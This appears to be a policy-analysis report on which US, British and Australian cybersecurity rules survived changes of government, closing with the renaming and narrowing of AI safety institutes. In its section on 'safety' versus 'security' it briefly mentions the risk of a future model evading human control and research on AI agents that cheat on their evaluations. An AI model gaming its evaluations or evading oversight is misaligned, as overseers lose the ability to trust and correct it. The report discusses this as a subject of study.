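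Few drafts from an outgoing administration's last weeks do as well as the rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI). Officials never finished the contract clause for software attestations, for example. The CUI rule had an advantage because defence contractors had been working to the same NIST standard since 2017. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies would rather meet one standard than several, and it has already spent money on meeting this one, so it has a reason to support the rule.

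### Foreign suppliers

In May 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which lets the Secretary of Commerce block information technology transactions with companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. The order depends on a declared national emergency, which ends after a year unless the president renews it. Biden renewed the emergency four times.

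Biden did reverse some actions Trump took under these powers. In June 2021 he revoked orders against TikTok, WeChat and several Chinese payment apps, and told the Commerce Department to review such apps under the 2019 order instead.

In June 2024 the department used the order for its first outright ban, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates from its maker, so the department feared that the Russian government could use it to steal data or install malicious code. Kaspersky denied being a threat. The first Trump administration had already told federal agencies to remove the software in 2017, and Congress had put that ban into law. Biden extended the ban to everyone by barring new sales from July 2024 and updates from the end of September. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved its customers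 to another company's product, so lifting the ban now would not bring them back.

Four days before Biden left office, the department used the same order to publish a rule on connected cars, which exchange data with outside networks. The rule bans the import and sale of cars with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain hardware from model year 2030. Congress could have cancelled such a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump's officials could have postponed it, but neither did, and it took effect in March 2025.

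### Data transfers

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers was almost as late. Biden ordered it in February 2024, and the department published the final version on 8 January 2025. It bars American companies from selling large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. It also sets security conditions for giving vendors, employees and investors from those countries access to such data. The limit for "bulk" is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 10,000 people for health records. A broker could not, for example, sell a Chinese advertising firm the location histories of 5,000 phones.

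The data transfer rule took effect on 8 April 2025 under Trump. Kim and Rubin, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, called this "a rare showing of continuity across administrations". In June 2025, by contrast, the SEC withdrew Biden-era proposals to make investment advisers adopt cybersecurity policies and report incidents. Kim and Rubin saw a wider pattern of the administration easing duties on domestic companies while paying more attention to foreign threats. The data rule fits that pattern only partly, because American companies bear much of its cost.

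### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

Obama ordered NIST to write the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2013, and NIST published the first version a year later after consulting industry. The framework sorts security work into broad functions, such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them, so that a company can compare its current practices with its goals. It is voluntary for companies, and Congress told NIST in 2014 to keep supporting such voluntary standards. In May 2017, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework. NIST revised it in 2018 and again under Biden in 2024, when it added a function on how managers oversee security.

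It may have lasted because it is voluntary, so companies have no need to lobby against it. Trump's June 2025 order supports this explanation, since it kept NIST's secure software guidance but dropped the plan to require vendors to follow it.

The framework's voluntary status explains only why it has few opponents. CISA's Secure by Design campaign was also voluntary, and it lost both of its leaders in 2025. The framework probably did better because others had built it into their own work. TSA, for example, drew on it when writing the proposed pipeline rule. This usefulness seems to explain why governments kept paying to update it. It is much harder to tell whether the framework still has its intended effect, because companies do not have to report how well they follow it.

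### Sunk cost or shared threat

Policies that had one of the two features without the other help to separate the explanations:

| Policy | Had companies already paid? | Aimed at named foreign adversaries? | Result under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attestations | Yes | No | Revoked |
| CMMC outside assessments | Less than 3% of them | No, though foreign spying is a main concern | Suspended |
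| Connected cars rule | Probably few | Yes | Took effect |
| Data transfer rule | Probably few | Yes | Took effect |

The first and last rows are the clearest comparison. Vendors had spent money adapting to the attestations, and OMB ended them anyway. The data transfer rule was 12 days old when Trump took office, so companies had had little time to spend money on complying, and he let it go ahead. This suggests that a threat both parties recognise does more to keep a rule in place than sunk cost does, though four cases under one president cannot settle the matter.

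Agreement about a threat is not enough to keep a rule in place. Both parties accept that foreign hackers steal weapons data from small suppliers, yet the administration suspended the assessments meant to prevent it. The rules may have fared differently because of what they require. The data and car rules mainly tell companies whom not to deal with, and the data rule's thresholds spare most small firms. CMMC would have required tens of thousands of companies to prove that their security was adequate, and the SBA represented the small ones inside the government.

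A rule that both parties support can also go unenforced when a president has other priorities. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay repeatedly in 2025 while he negotiated a sale. A ban would have affected TikTok's roughly 170 million American users, while Kaspersky's customers could easily switch to another antivirus program.

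## Which features go with survival, with a test in Britain and Australia

The table below compares twenty American cases to see which features go with survival. A policy has dedicated money if Congress funds a standing programme for the work. It has organised beneficiaries if some group with staff and influence gains from it and would defend it. It counts as targeting foreigners only if it specifically restricts or attacks foreign governments, companies or people. A broader definition would include nearly all twenty, since foreign hackers were part of the reason for them.

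| Policy | Instrument | Expiry, and who can renew | Dedicated money | Who pays | Organised beneficiaries | Targets foreigners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software attestations | OMB memoranda | None | No | Software vendors | Weakly | No | Revoked |
| Software liability | Proposed statute | None | No | Software companies | No | No | Never enacted |
| CISA's patching directive | Agency directive | None | No | Federal agencies | No | No | Kept |
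| Pipeline directives | Agency directives | Yearly, TSA | No | Pipeline companies | No | No | Kept |
| Ship and port rule | Final rule | None | No | Ship and port operators | No | No | Kept |
| Water inspections | Agency memorandum | None | No | States and utilities | No | No | Revoked |
| CIRCIA | Statute awaiting a rule | None | Yes | Infrastructure companies | No | No | Hollowed out so far |
| SEC incident rule | Final rule | None | No | Listed companies | No | No | Kept |
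| 2015 information-sharing law | Statute | 2025, Congress | No | Almost nobody | Yes | No | Lapsed, then revived |
| CISA's voluntary help | Statute, in general terms | None | Yes | Taxpayers | Weakly | No | Hollowed out |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | None | No | Taxpayers | No | No | Hollowed out |
| PPD-20, Obama's rules for cyber operations | Classified directive | None | No | The military, in delays | Yes | No | Revoked |
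| Disrupting hackers abroad | Statute and classified memoranda | None | Yes | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| 2015 sanctions order | Executive order | Yearly, president | No | Foreign hackers | No | Yes | Kept |
| CMMC | Final rule | None | No | Defence contractors | Yes, but few | No | Narrowed |
| Kaspersky ban | Agency order | Yearly, president | No | Kaspersky and its customers | No | Yes | Kept |
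| Connected cars rule | Final rule | Yearly, president | No | Car makers | No | Yes | Kept |
| Data transfer rule | Final rule | Yearly, president | No | Companies that trade data | No | Yes | Kept |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Voluntary standard | None | Yes | Companies that choose it | Weakly | No | Kept |
| TikTok law | Statute | None | No | TikTok and its users | No | Yes | Hollowed out |

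The table leaves out policies that are still drafts or too new to have been through a change of government. It also leaves out the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, because outsiders cannot tell what became of it.

### What separates the kept policies from the rest

Ten of the twenty policies count as kept. The feature that best separates them from the others is a binding rule, directive or order that an agency has finished and issued under a power Congress gave it. Eight policies have that feature and seven of them are kept, against three of the other twelve. Targeting foreigners also goes with survival, though less strongly: five of six such policies are kept, against five of the other fourteen. Together the two features sort the cases fairly well:

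| Policies kept | Targets foreigners | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Finished agency rule, directive or order | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Anything else | 2 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Statutes protected policies less well than their place at the top of the ranking of instruments would suggest. Congress repealed none of them, but all four policies that rested on a statute alone lost some or all of their effect. One still needed a rule, one expired, one lost its staff, and the president declined to enforce the fourth. A statute seems to protect a policy best once an agency has used it to impose a specific duty.

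Expiry dates did less harm than the fate of the 2015 information-sharing law suggests. That law needed Congress to renew it, and it lapsed twice. TSA or the president can renew five of the other policies alone, year by year, and they have renewed all five.

The other columns explain little about which policies survive. American companies bear most of the cost of nine policies, and five of those are kept, about the same share as among the rest. This weighs against the view that the Trump administration simply removed burdens on business. Of the four policies with clearly organised beneficiaries, only the disruption of hackers abroad is kept, which does not support policy feedback. Of the four policies Congress funded, two are kept and two are hollowed out.

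Three cases do not fit the pattern. The NIST framework has neither feature and has survived every change of government since 2014. CMMC was a final rule, but the Pentagon suspended its main requirement. The TikTok law had a foreign target, but a ban would also have affected millions of American users.

### What twenty hand-picked cases cannot show

Eighteen of the twenty results date from Trump's second term, so the table may partly reflect one president's preferences. Most of the "kept" labels rest on less than two years of evidence, and some results may soon change. A strong CIRCIA rule, for example, would strengthen the pattern.

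Chance could also explain some of the gap in the table. If targeting foreigners made no difference, assigning the ten "kept" labels at random would still produce a gap that wide about one time in seven. For finished agency rules and orders, the figure is about one in fifty, but that overstates the evidence because the category was defined only after the results were known.

The sample also overrepresents disputed policies and misses those that nobody writes about. Half of the policies in it lost something, whereas presidents have left most of their predecessors' executive orders alone. If Foster is right about which causes get a statute, it is hard to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of political support in the American record.

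### A test where repeal is easy

That separation is easier to make in a parliamentary system because legal form gives much less protection there. A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 with a majority of more than 150 seats, enough to repeal any Conservative law. Australia is a weaker test because Labor, which defeated the Coalition (the Liberal and National parties) in May 2022, won the lower house but held only 26 of the 76 Senate seats and needed other senators' votes to pass or repeal laws.

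If legal difficulty were the main reason policies last, many of the Conservative and Coalition policies should have gone.

### Britain: the National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on security and helps them deal with serious attacks. It opened in 2016 under a Conservative government as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. No statute created it, so Labour could have closed it or merged it into another body without a vote in Parliament.

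Labour kept the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to a minister's speech in the Commons debate transcript *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes the warning about AI and software flaws that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave when he launched its annual report in November 2026. Britain publishes one combined budget for its intelligence agencies, so a slow loss of capacity would be hard to see from outside.

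CISA does similar work to the NCSC and has its own statute, but its staff shrank sharply in 2025. The difference is probably political, since Labour had no quarrel with the NCSC like the one Trump had with CISA.

The government's cyber policy team has also been through a reorganisation. A new Labour prime minister rearranged the departments in July 2026, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) reports that the team moved to a new department with its staff and funding. The US State Department's cyber bureau fared worse in its reorganisation, even though it had a statutory basis.

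A Conservative-led government introduced Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, in 2014. Organisations earned a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, according to the same newsletter. Labour has built on the scheme through a voluntary pledge, in which more than 140 firms promise to require the certificate across their supply chains.

### Britain: connected products and Huawei

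The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 covers consumer devices that connect to a network, such as cameras, televisions and smart speakers. Manufacturers may not sell them with a universal default password, must publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, about ten weeks before Labour won the election. Labour has left them in place, so the policy counts as kept. It puts duties on companies and has no foreign target. In the United States, policies with both features often did not survive unless an agency had already finished the rule.

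Removing Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, cost companies much more. In July 2020 Oliver Dowden, the Conservative minister responsible, ordered it out of Britain's 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027. He expected this to delay 5G by up to two years and cost up to £2 billion, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*. He also promised that an "irreversible path" to removal would be in place by the next election. A 2021 law gave the government the power to issue such orders, and in October 2022 the government served legal notices on 35 operators. The notices allowed more time for two interim steps, partly because of the pandemic, but kept the 2027 deadline.

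A minister can withdraw or change these notices, so they have about as little legal protection as an American agency directive. Labour had no wish to withdraw them. PoliticsHome reported that in 2020 its digital spokeswoman, Chi Onwurah, had called the Conservatives' handling of Huawei "incomprehensibly negligent" because they had acted too late. By 2024 Dowden's promise had also largely come true. Operators had been unable to buy new Huawei 5G equipment for more than three years, and reversing course would have meant paying to change their networks twice.

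The policy counts as kept, but the last part of the work remains. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported in January that replacement was taking longer than the industry had expected and that London's 5G service had fallen behind other cities'. The policy will face a harder test if operators ask Labour for more time in 2027.

### Britain: the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

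Labour has also taken up a proposal that the Conservatives failed to enact. Britain's only general cybersecurity rules date from 2018, when the government implemented an EU directive. They cover transport, energy, drinking water, health, digital infrastructure and some online services. Official reviews in 2020 and 2022 found them inadequate, but the Conservative government abandoned its attempts to update them, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

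Labour announced a bill within ten working days of taking office. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security and resilience policy statement* (2025) acknowledges that the proposals drew on Conservative consultations from 2022 and 2023. The bill would extend the rules to large data centres, critical suppliers and an estimated 900 to 1,100 managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), organisations would have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the NCSC.

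The Conservatives said they "support that principle". Their spokeswoman, Julia Lopez, objected mainly that enforcement of the 2018 rules had been slow and "often toothless", with few significant penalties and sometimes more than two years between an incident and a fine. She also disliked the plan to fund regulators by charging the companies they oversee. If she is right about enforcement, the 2018 rules were partly ineffective under her own party, and Labour has left them that way while it works on the replacement.

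Most of the pressure in Parliament has been to add to the bill. In October 2026 the House of Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). MPs had earlier rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause requiring a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In August the government itself was considering a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026).

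The process has been slow despite agreement. Martin puts the bill's development at more than five years. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official record, shows that the bill was introduced on 12 November 2025, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December 2026.

Since Britain left the EU, ministers have needed a new act to amend the 2018 rules. This has protected the rules from hostile ministers but also let them fall out of date. The bill would let ministers change them by regulation, in almost all cases after consultation, and Parliament would always have the final say. That is sensible for a fast-moving subject, but a later government could use the same power to weaken the rules.

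The bill also leaves out most of the public sector. The government has promised to hold its departments to equivalent standards under an action plan backed by more than £210 million. Dowden, by then in opposition, warned from experience that ministers talk about cybersecurity until other priorities overtake it, and said that legal duties force them to think about it. Labour's conduct supports him, because the action plan replaced a Conservative one whose 2030 target Labour judged out of reach.

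### Australia

The Coalition passed the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act in 2018, largely out of concern about foreign ownership and espionage. At first it covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Amendments in 2021 and 2022 extended it to eleven sectors, gave the government a last-resort power to intervene during a serious attack, and added duties to report incidents and manage risks. Operators must report an incident within 12 hours if it significantly affects their services. Parliament passed the second set of amendments weeks before the May 2022 election.

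That timing would have put an American rule in danger. But Labor had supported the amendments in opposition, after a committee of both main parties examined them, and it finished implementing them in office. The reporting duty took full effect in July 2022, and in February 2023 Labor made the rules requiring operators to adopt risk management programmes.

Labor was dissatisfied with the law it inherited. After hackers stole the data of millions of customers of the telephone company Optus in September 2022, the cybersecurity minister, Clare O'Neil, called the law useless for handling such an incident. She wanted stronger powers, and in 2024 Parliament let the government order companies to repair seriously deficient risk programmes. The law counts as kept because Labor sought to strengthen it.

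The Cyber Security Act 2024 was part of the same package. It requires larger businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours, requires makers of smart devices to meet security standards much like Britain's, and sets up a board to review major incidents. The Coalition supported the act and had itself proposed ransomware reporting in 2021. But Labor won again in May 2025, so no new government has yet had the chance to undo it. The board will be useful to compare with the American Cyber Safety Review Board, which was not established by statute.

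### Agreement between parties as a cause in its own right

The technology security policies that Labour in Britain and Labor in Australia inherited have mostly lasted, and several have grown, with little legal protection. Having a statute does not guarantee that a British policy will survive. The Conservatives' act on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda became law on 25 April 2024, four days before the rules on connected products took effect, and both policies were backed by statutes from the same Parliament. Labour had opposed the Rwanda scheme and ended it within days of winning the election, and Parliament repealed the act in 2025. In Australia, the Coalition abolished an earlier Labor government's carbon price within a year of taking office in 2013.

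Agreement between the parties therefore seems to preserve a policy by itself, and is more than a side effect of laws that are hard to repeal. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because both new governments revisited and extended these policies. The permanent civil service may also help policies survive. British and Australian officials mostly keep their posts when the government changes, whereas a US president appoints about 4,000 people. Officials who worked on the Conservatives' consultations could therefore carry the ideas over to Labour, which probably helped the cyber bill. But a permanent civil service cannot be enough to preserve a policy, since civil servants also worked on the Rwanda scheme, which Labour scrapped.

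A more serious weakness is that both changes of government went from right to left. Left-wing parties are usually more comfortable regulating companies, and most of the American losses came when power moved from left to right. The British and Australian evidence would be much stronger if a right-wing government inherited the Cyber Security and Resilience rules or the 2024 act and kept them. The Conservatives' and the Coalition's support for these measures suggests that they would, though a party gives up nothing by supporting a measure while in opposition.

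Agreement between the parties is not always enough in the United States either, since one senator could hold up the renewal of the widely supported 2015 information-sharing law. In Britain a government with a majority can overcome one opponent. For a policy that both parties want, the main danger in the United States is a step that requires Congress to act, while in Britain it is mostly delay. A policy's legal form matters more when one party opposes the policy, and it gives much better protection in the United States than in Britain.

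## AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI models in the same week of November 2023, and neither did so by statute. Both countries changed governments within 15 months, and both new governments kept the institute and renamed it. The institutes have since diverged. The American one has about an eighth of the British one's budget and has had no permanent director since July 2026.

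### How the American institute began

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, Biden told the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidelines for testing AI models. The order did not mention an institute, but two days later the department announced one as a new unit of NIST, using powers NIST already had. The institute could not regulate anyone, so it depended on AI companies agreeing to let it test their models.

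The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the White House. Under her the institute drafted guidelines on how developers should keep people from misusing their models, for example to make weapons. The software trade association SIIA, which has nearly 400 member companies, sent Kelly detailed comments on the draft guidelines in September 2024 (*Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024). A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and it later tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart. In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco.

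### Why it outlived the order

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, NIST lost the order's instructions but kept the AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. This protected the institute only briefly. Trump had also ordered a review of everything that followed from the revoked orders, and the Commerce Secretary could have closed the institute without asking Congress.

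Kelly left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST (NIST 2025). He presented the change as a break with Biden officials who, he said, had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Lutnick could have abolished the institute as easily as he renamed it, so its legal form cannot explain why he kept it. One likely reason is that it required nothing of companies that they had not agreed to. It was even useful to them, because government specialists can test for dangers that companies cannot easily test for themselves, such as AI models helping with nuclear weapons. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. The institute was also cheap, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million for 2024 and the same amount for 2026.

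The Trump administration also found a use for CAISI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it several tasks, and that autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its ability to compare Chinese models with American ones is useful to a government that treats AI as a race with China.

### What changed with the name

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
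|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | The same |
| Main tasks | Testing models before release; guidelines on safety and misuse; building the international network | Testing for security risks; assessing foreign models; helping industry write voluntary standards; opposing foreign regulation |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly, for about a year | Two in 2026, both soon gone |
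| Testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in May 2026 |
| Named models in published tests | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese |
| Money from Congress | Up to $10 million for 2024 | Up to $10 million for 2026 |

The new task list made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for AI testing. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reports that the department adjusted the centre's priorities to suit that role. Three of the six tasks on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concern foreign countries. They include looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

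Slides that the centre's chief of staff presented in March 2026 go further in the same direction. They list five focus areas, starting with the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, and none is testing models for dangerous capabilities (NIST (2026)). But the testing continued, and two months later the centre signed agreements for pre-release evaluations with three more developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

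### The losses of 2026

The centre's difficulties came more than a year after the change of government, under the administration that had renamed it. In March 2026 it was still recruiting experts for its growing work under the AI Action Plan (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, who was gone in less than a week (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head in addition to his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

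The White House was meanwhile taking more control. A June 2026 order gave some of the government's model testing to the National Security Agency. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre.

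The centre also got a third name. In September Trump began a campaign to call AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (The shorter name is used here throughout, since the work did not change with the letters.)

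A more serious change restricted what the public can learn. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

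NIST's list of updates shows that the centre published assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai in the summer of 2026, along with a joint exercise with the British institute. It has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, with comments open until February 2027. The centre still publishes its methods and its findings on Chinese models, but outsiders seem to have lost an independent account of what the strongest American models can do.

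The administration has been just as secretive about the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August. It had not released the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

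On the outcome scale, the institute was renamed in June 2025 and has been narrowed since. It is too early to call it "hollowed out" while the renamed centre is signing agreements, testing models and publishing guidance, but that label would fit if the senior staff leave for the White House and nobody replaces them.

Much of this was predictable from the cybersecurity cases. Policies aimed at foreign adversaries mostly lasted, and so did the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary and useful to other bodies. CAISI's work on Chinese models resembles those policies, and its work on testing methods resembles the framework. Its public reports on American models are closer to the work of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which publicly criticised companies and did not last. The comparison has limits, because the centre's reports were technical and did not assign blame. Officials may also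 have had a sound reason to withhold some results, since a detailed account of how a model can help attackers might be useful to them.

### Moving closer to the White House

Critics fear that White House officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that a centre closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Ten million dollars is very little for testing models that cost far more to train, and Kratsios and Cairncross have more influence over the budget than a NIST unit with an acting head.

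On balance, though, the move seems to make the centre less durable. Most White House policy staff leave when the president does, while NIST's scientists are civil servants who usually stay. If the people who know how to test models work for two of Trump's advisers, even a president who wants to keep the policy may have to rebuild the team in January 2029. The centre will be five years old by then, and Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies' risk of closure starts to peak at about that age.

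### Britain: the same legal form, a different result

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, launched the British institute at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend and became part of the technology department. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour could have closed the institute without a vote in Parliament, but it kept the institute, its staff and its testing arrangements with AI companies.

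Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in late 2024 that he would legislate to make the institute independent. No such law has followed, so the institute still depends on ministers' goodwill and the companies' consent.

In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The announcement came three days after US Vice President JD Vance criticised the preoccupation with AI safety in a speech in Paris, and the new name probably helped with Washington.

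The British institute counts as renamed, and it has kept its capacity. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The British economy is also about an eighth the size of the American one, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much relative to the size of its economy.

The British and American institutes had the same weak legal basis, so the difference must come from politics and administration. Labour did not object to the British institute's original purpose, whereas the Trump administration associated "safety" with Biden's approach to regulation. British officials also kept their jobs through the election. The institute's value to Britain may matter too, because the country has few leading AI companies of its own and a respected testing body gives it a say in how American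 ones behave.

### South Korea

South Korea, another member of the international network, opened its institute in November 2024 under President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative. The National Assembly impeached him the following month after he declared martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party won the election of June 2025. Lee's government kept the institute, which joined other members of the network in testing AI agents that summer.

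Unlike the other two, the Korean institute has a statutory basis. The Assembly passed an AI law in December 2024 that allows the science minister to operate a safety institute. Lee's government let the law take effect in January 2026 but promised companies a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

The statute was probably not decisive in the survival of South Korea's institute. It permits the minister to run an institute but does not require one, and Lee's party already held the majority in the Assembly that passed it. Agreement between the parties is a simpler explanation, as in Britain. But power passed from right to left, as it did in Britain and Australia, so the case does not show whether an institute would survive a handover in the other direction.

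### From "safety" to "security"

"Security" usually refers to harm that someone intends, such as a cyberattack. "Safety" is wider and also covers accidents, unfair treatment and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Removing "safety" from an institute's name could therefore mean that it stops doing some of its work.

Britain's institute mostly kept its focus on safety. It dropped subjects that had never been central to its testing, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the safety problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

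In the United States the official purpose became narrower. Under its task list, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude the risk that a future model might evade human control, which is much harder to show than a model's ability to help write malware. The staff have not read the list that strictly, since one of the centre's research posts deals with AI agents that cheat on their evaluations. The international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

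The word "security" may have affected publication more than research. People expect safety findings to be public, as they are for cars, but readily accept that security findings are for officials. An administration that wanted to withhold test results would find that easier to justify if they were called security findings. Still, if the choice in 2025 was between a new name and closure, the new name was a small concession, and the British case shows that renaming an institute need not lead to secrecy or neglect.

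### The bill to write CAISI into law

On 18 June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) with sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none. The main terms are in the text that the committee adopted, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026):

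- The Commerce Secretary must establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and appoint a director within three months.
- The centre would test models under voluntary agreements, assess American and foreign systems, and help write voluntary standards. It would have no power to regulate.
- The director "may" publish evaluations. Information from companies would stay confidential, and no government could use it to regulate them.
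- The law would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and would expire five years after enactment.

The text also lets the Secretary bypass the usual hiring rules and pay specialists up to the vice president's salary, but for no more than 15 people. That limit could be read to cover all of the centre's appointments. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew the amendment.

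He did the same with an amendment to raise the yearly amount to $100 million. He called $20 million "insufficient" for so many duties but admitted that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to make the bill harder to pass. The $20 million would be about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

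According to the House Science Committee, members added to the centre's duties by adopting amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. All three are closer to "safety" than the centre's new name suggests.

The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since. The bill will die if it does not pass both houses before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The unanimous vote would not carry over, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill and take it back through committee, though a new committee could approve the same text quickly. Before this Congress ends, the sponsors could try to attach it to another bill that Congress has to pass.

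The next attempt may be part of a larger bill. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), combines a section on the centre with preemption, which would override many state AI laws. That would tie a proposal with almost no opposition to a widely opposed one. In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, has a separate bill to write the centre into law, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, co-sponsors it. In October Cantwell went further and proposed mandatory standards for frontier models, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Roll Call noted at the time that she could chair the Commerce Committee again if Democrats won the Senate in the midterm elections.

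### Would a statute protect it?

A statute would protect the centre from closure, but closure has not been the problem. CISA has a statute but still lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has no permanent director. Under Obernolte's bill, a Commerce Secretary could legally appoint a director, leave most of the jobs empty and publish nothing.

The funding is no more secure. Authorising $20 million only permits Congress to spend that much, and each year's spending act sets the actual amount. For 2026, Congress set a ceiling of $10 million and did not require the department to spend it all.

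The expiry date adds a risk that the centre does not face today. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the law would lapse in early 2032 unless Congress renewed it, and Congress has let the 2015 information-sharing law lapse twice. The Commerce Department could probably keep the centre going without the law, as it does now, but a lapse would give officials who wanted to close it an easy opportunity.

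A statute would still have some value because it would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre by announcement, and a later president who wanted to revive it would only need to hire people. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages, which would make a decline harder to hide. The centre's director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

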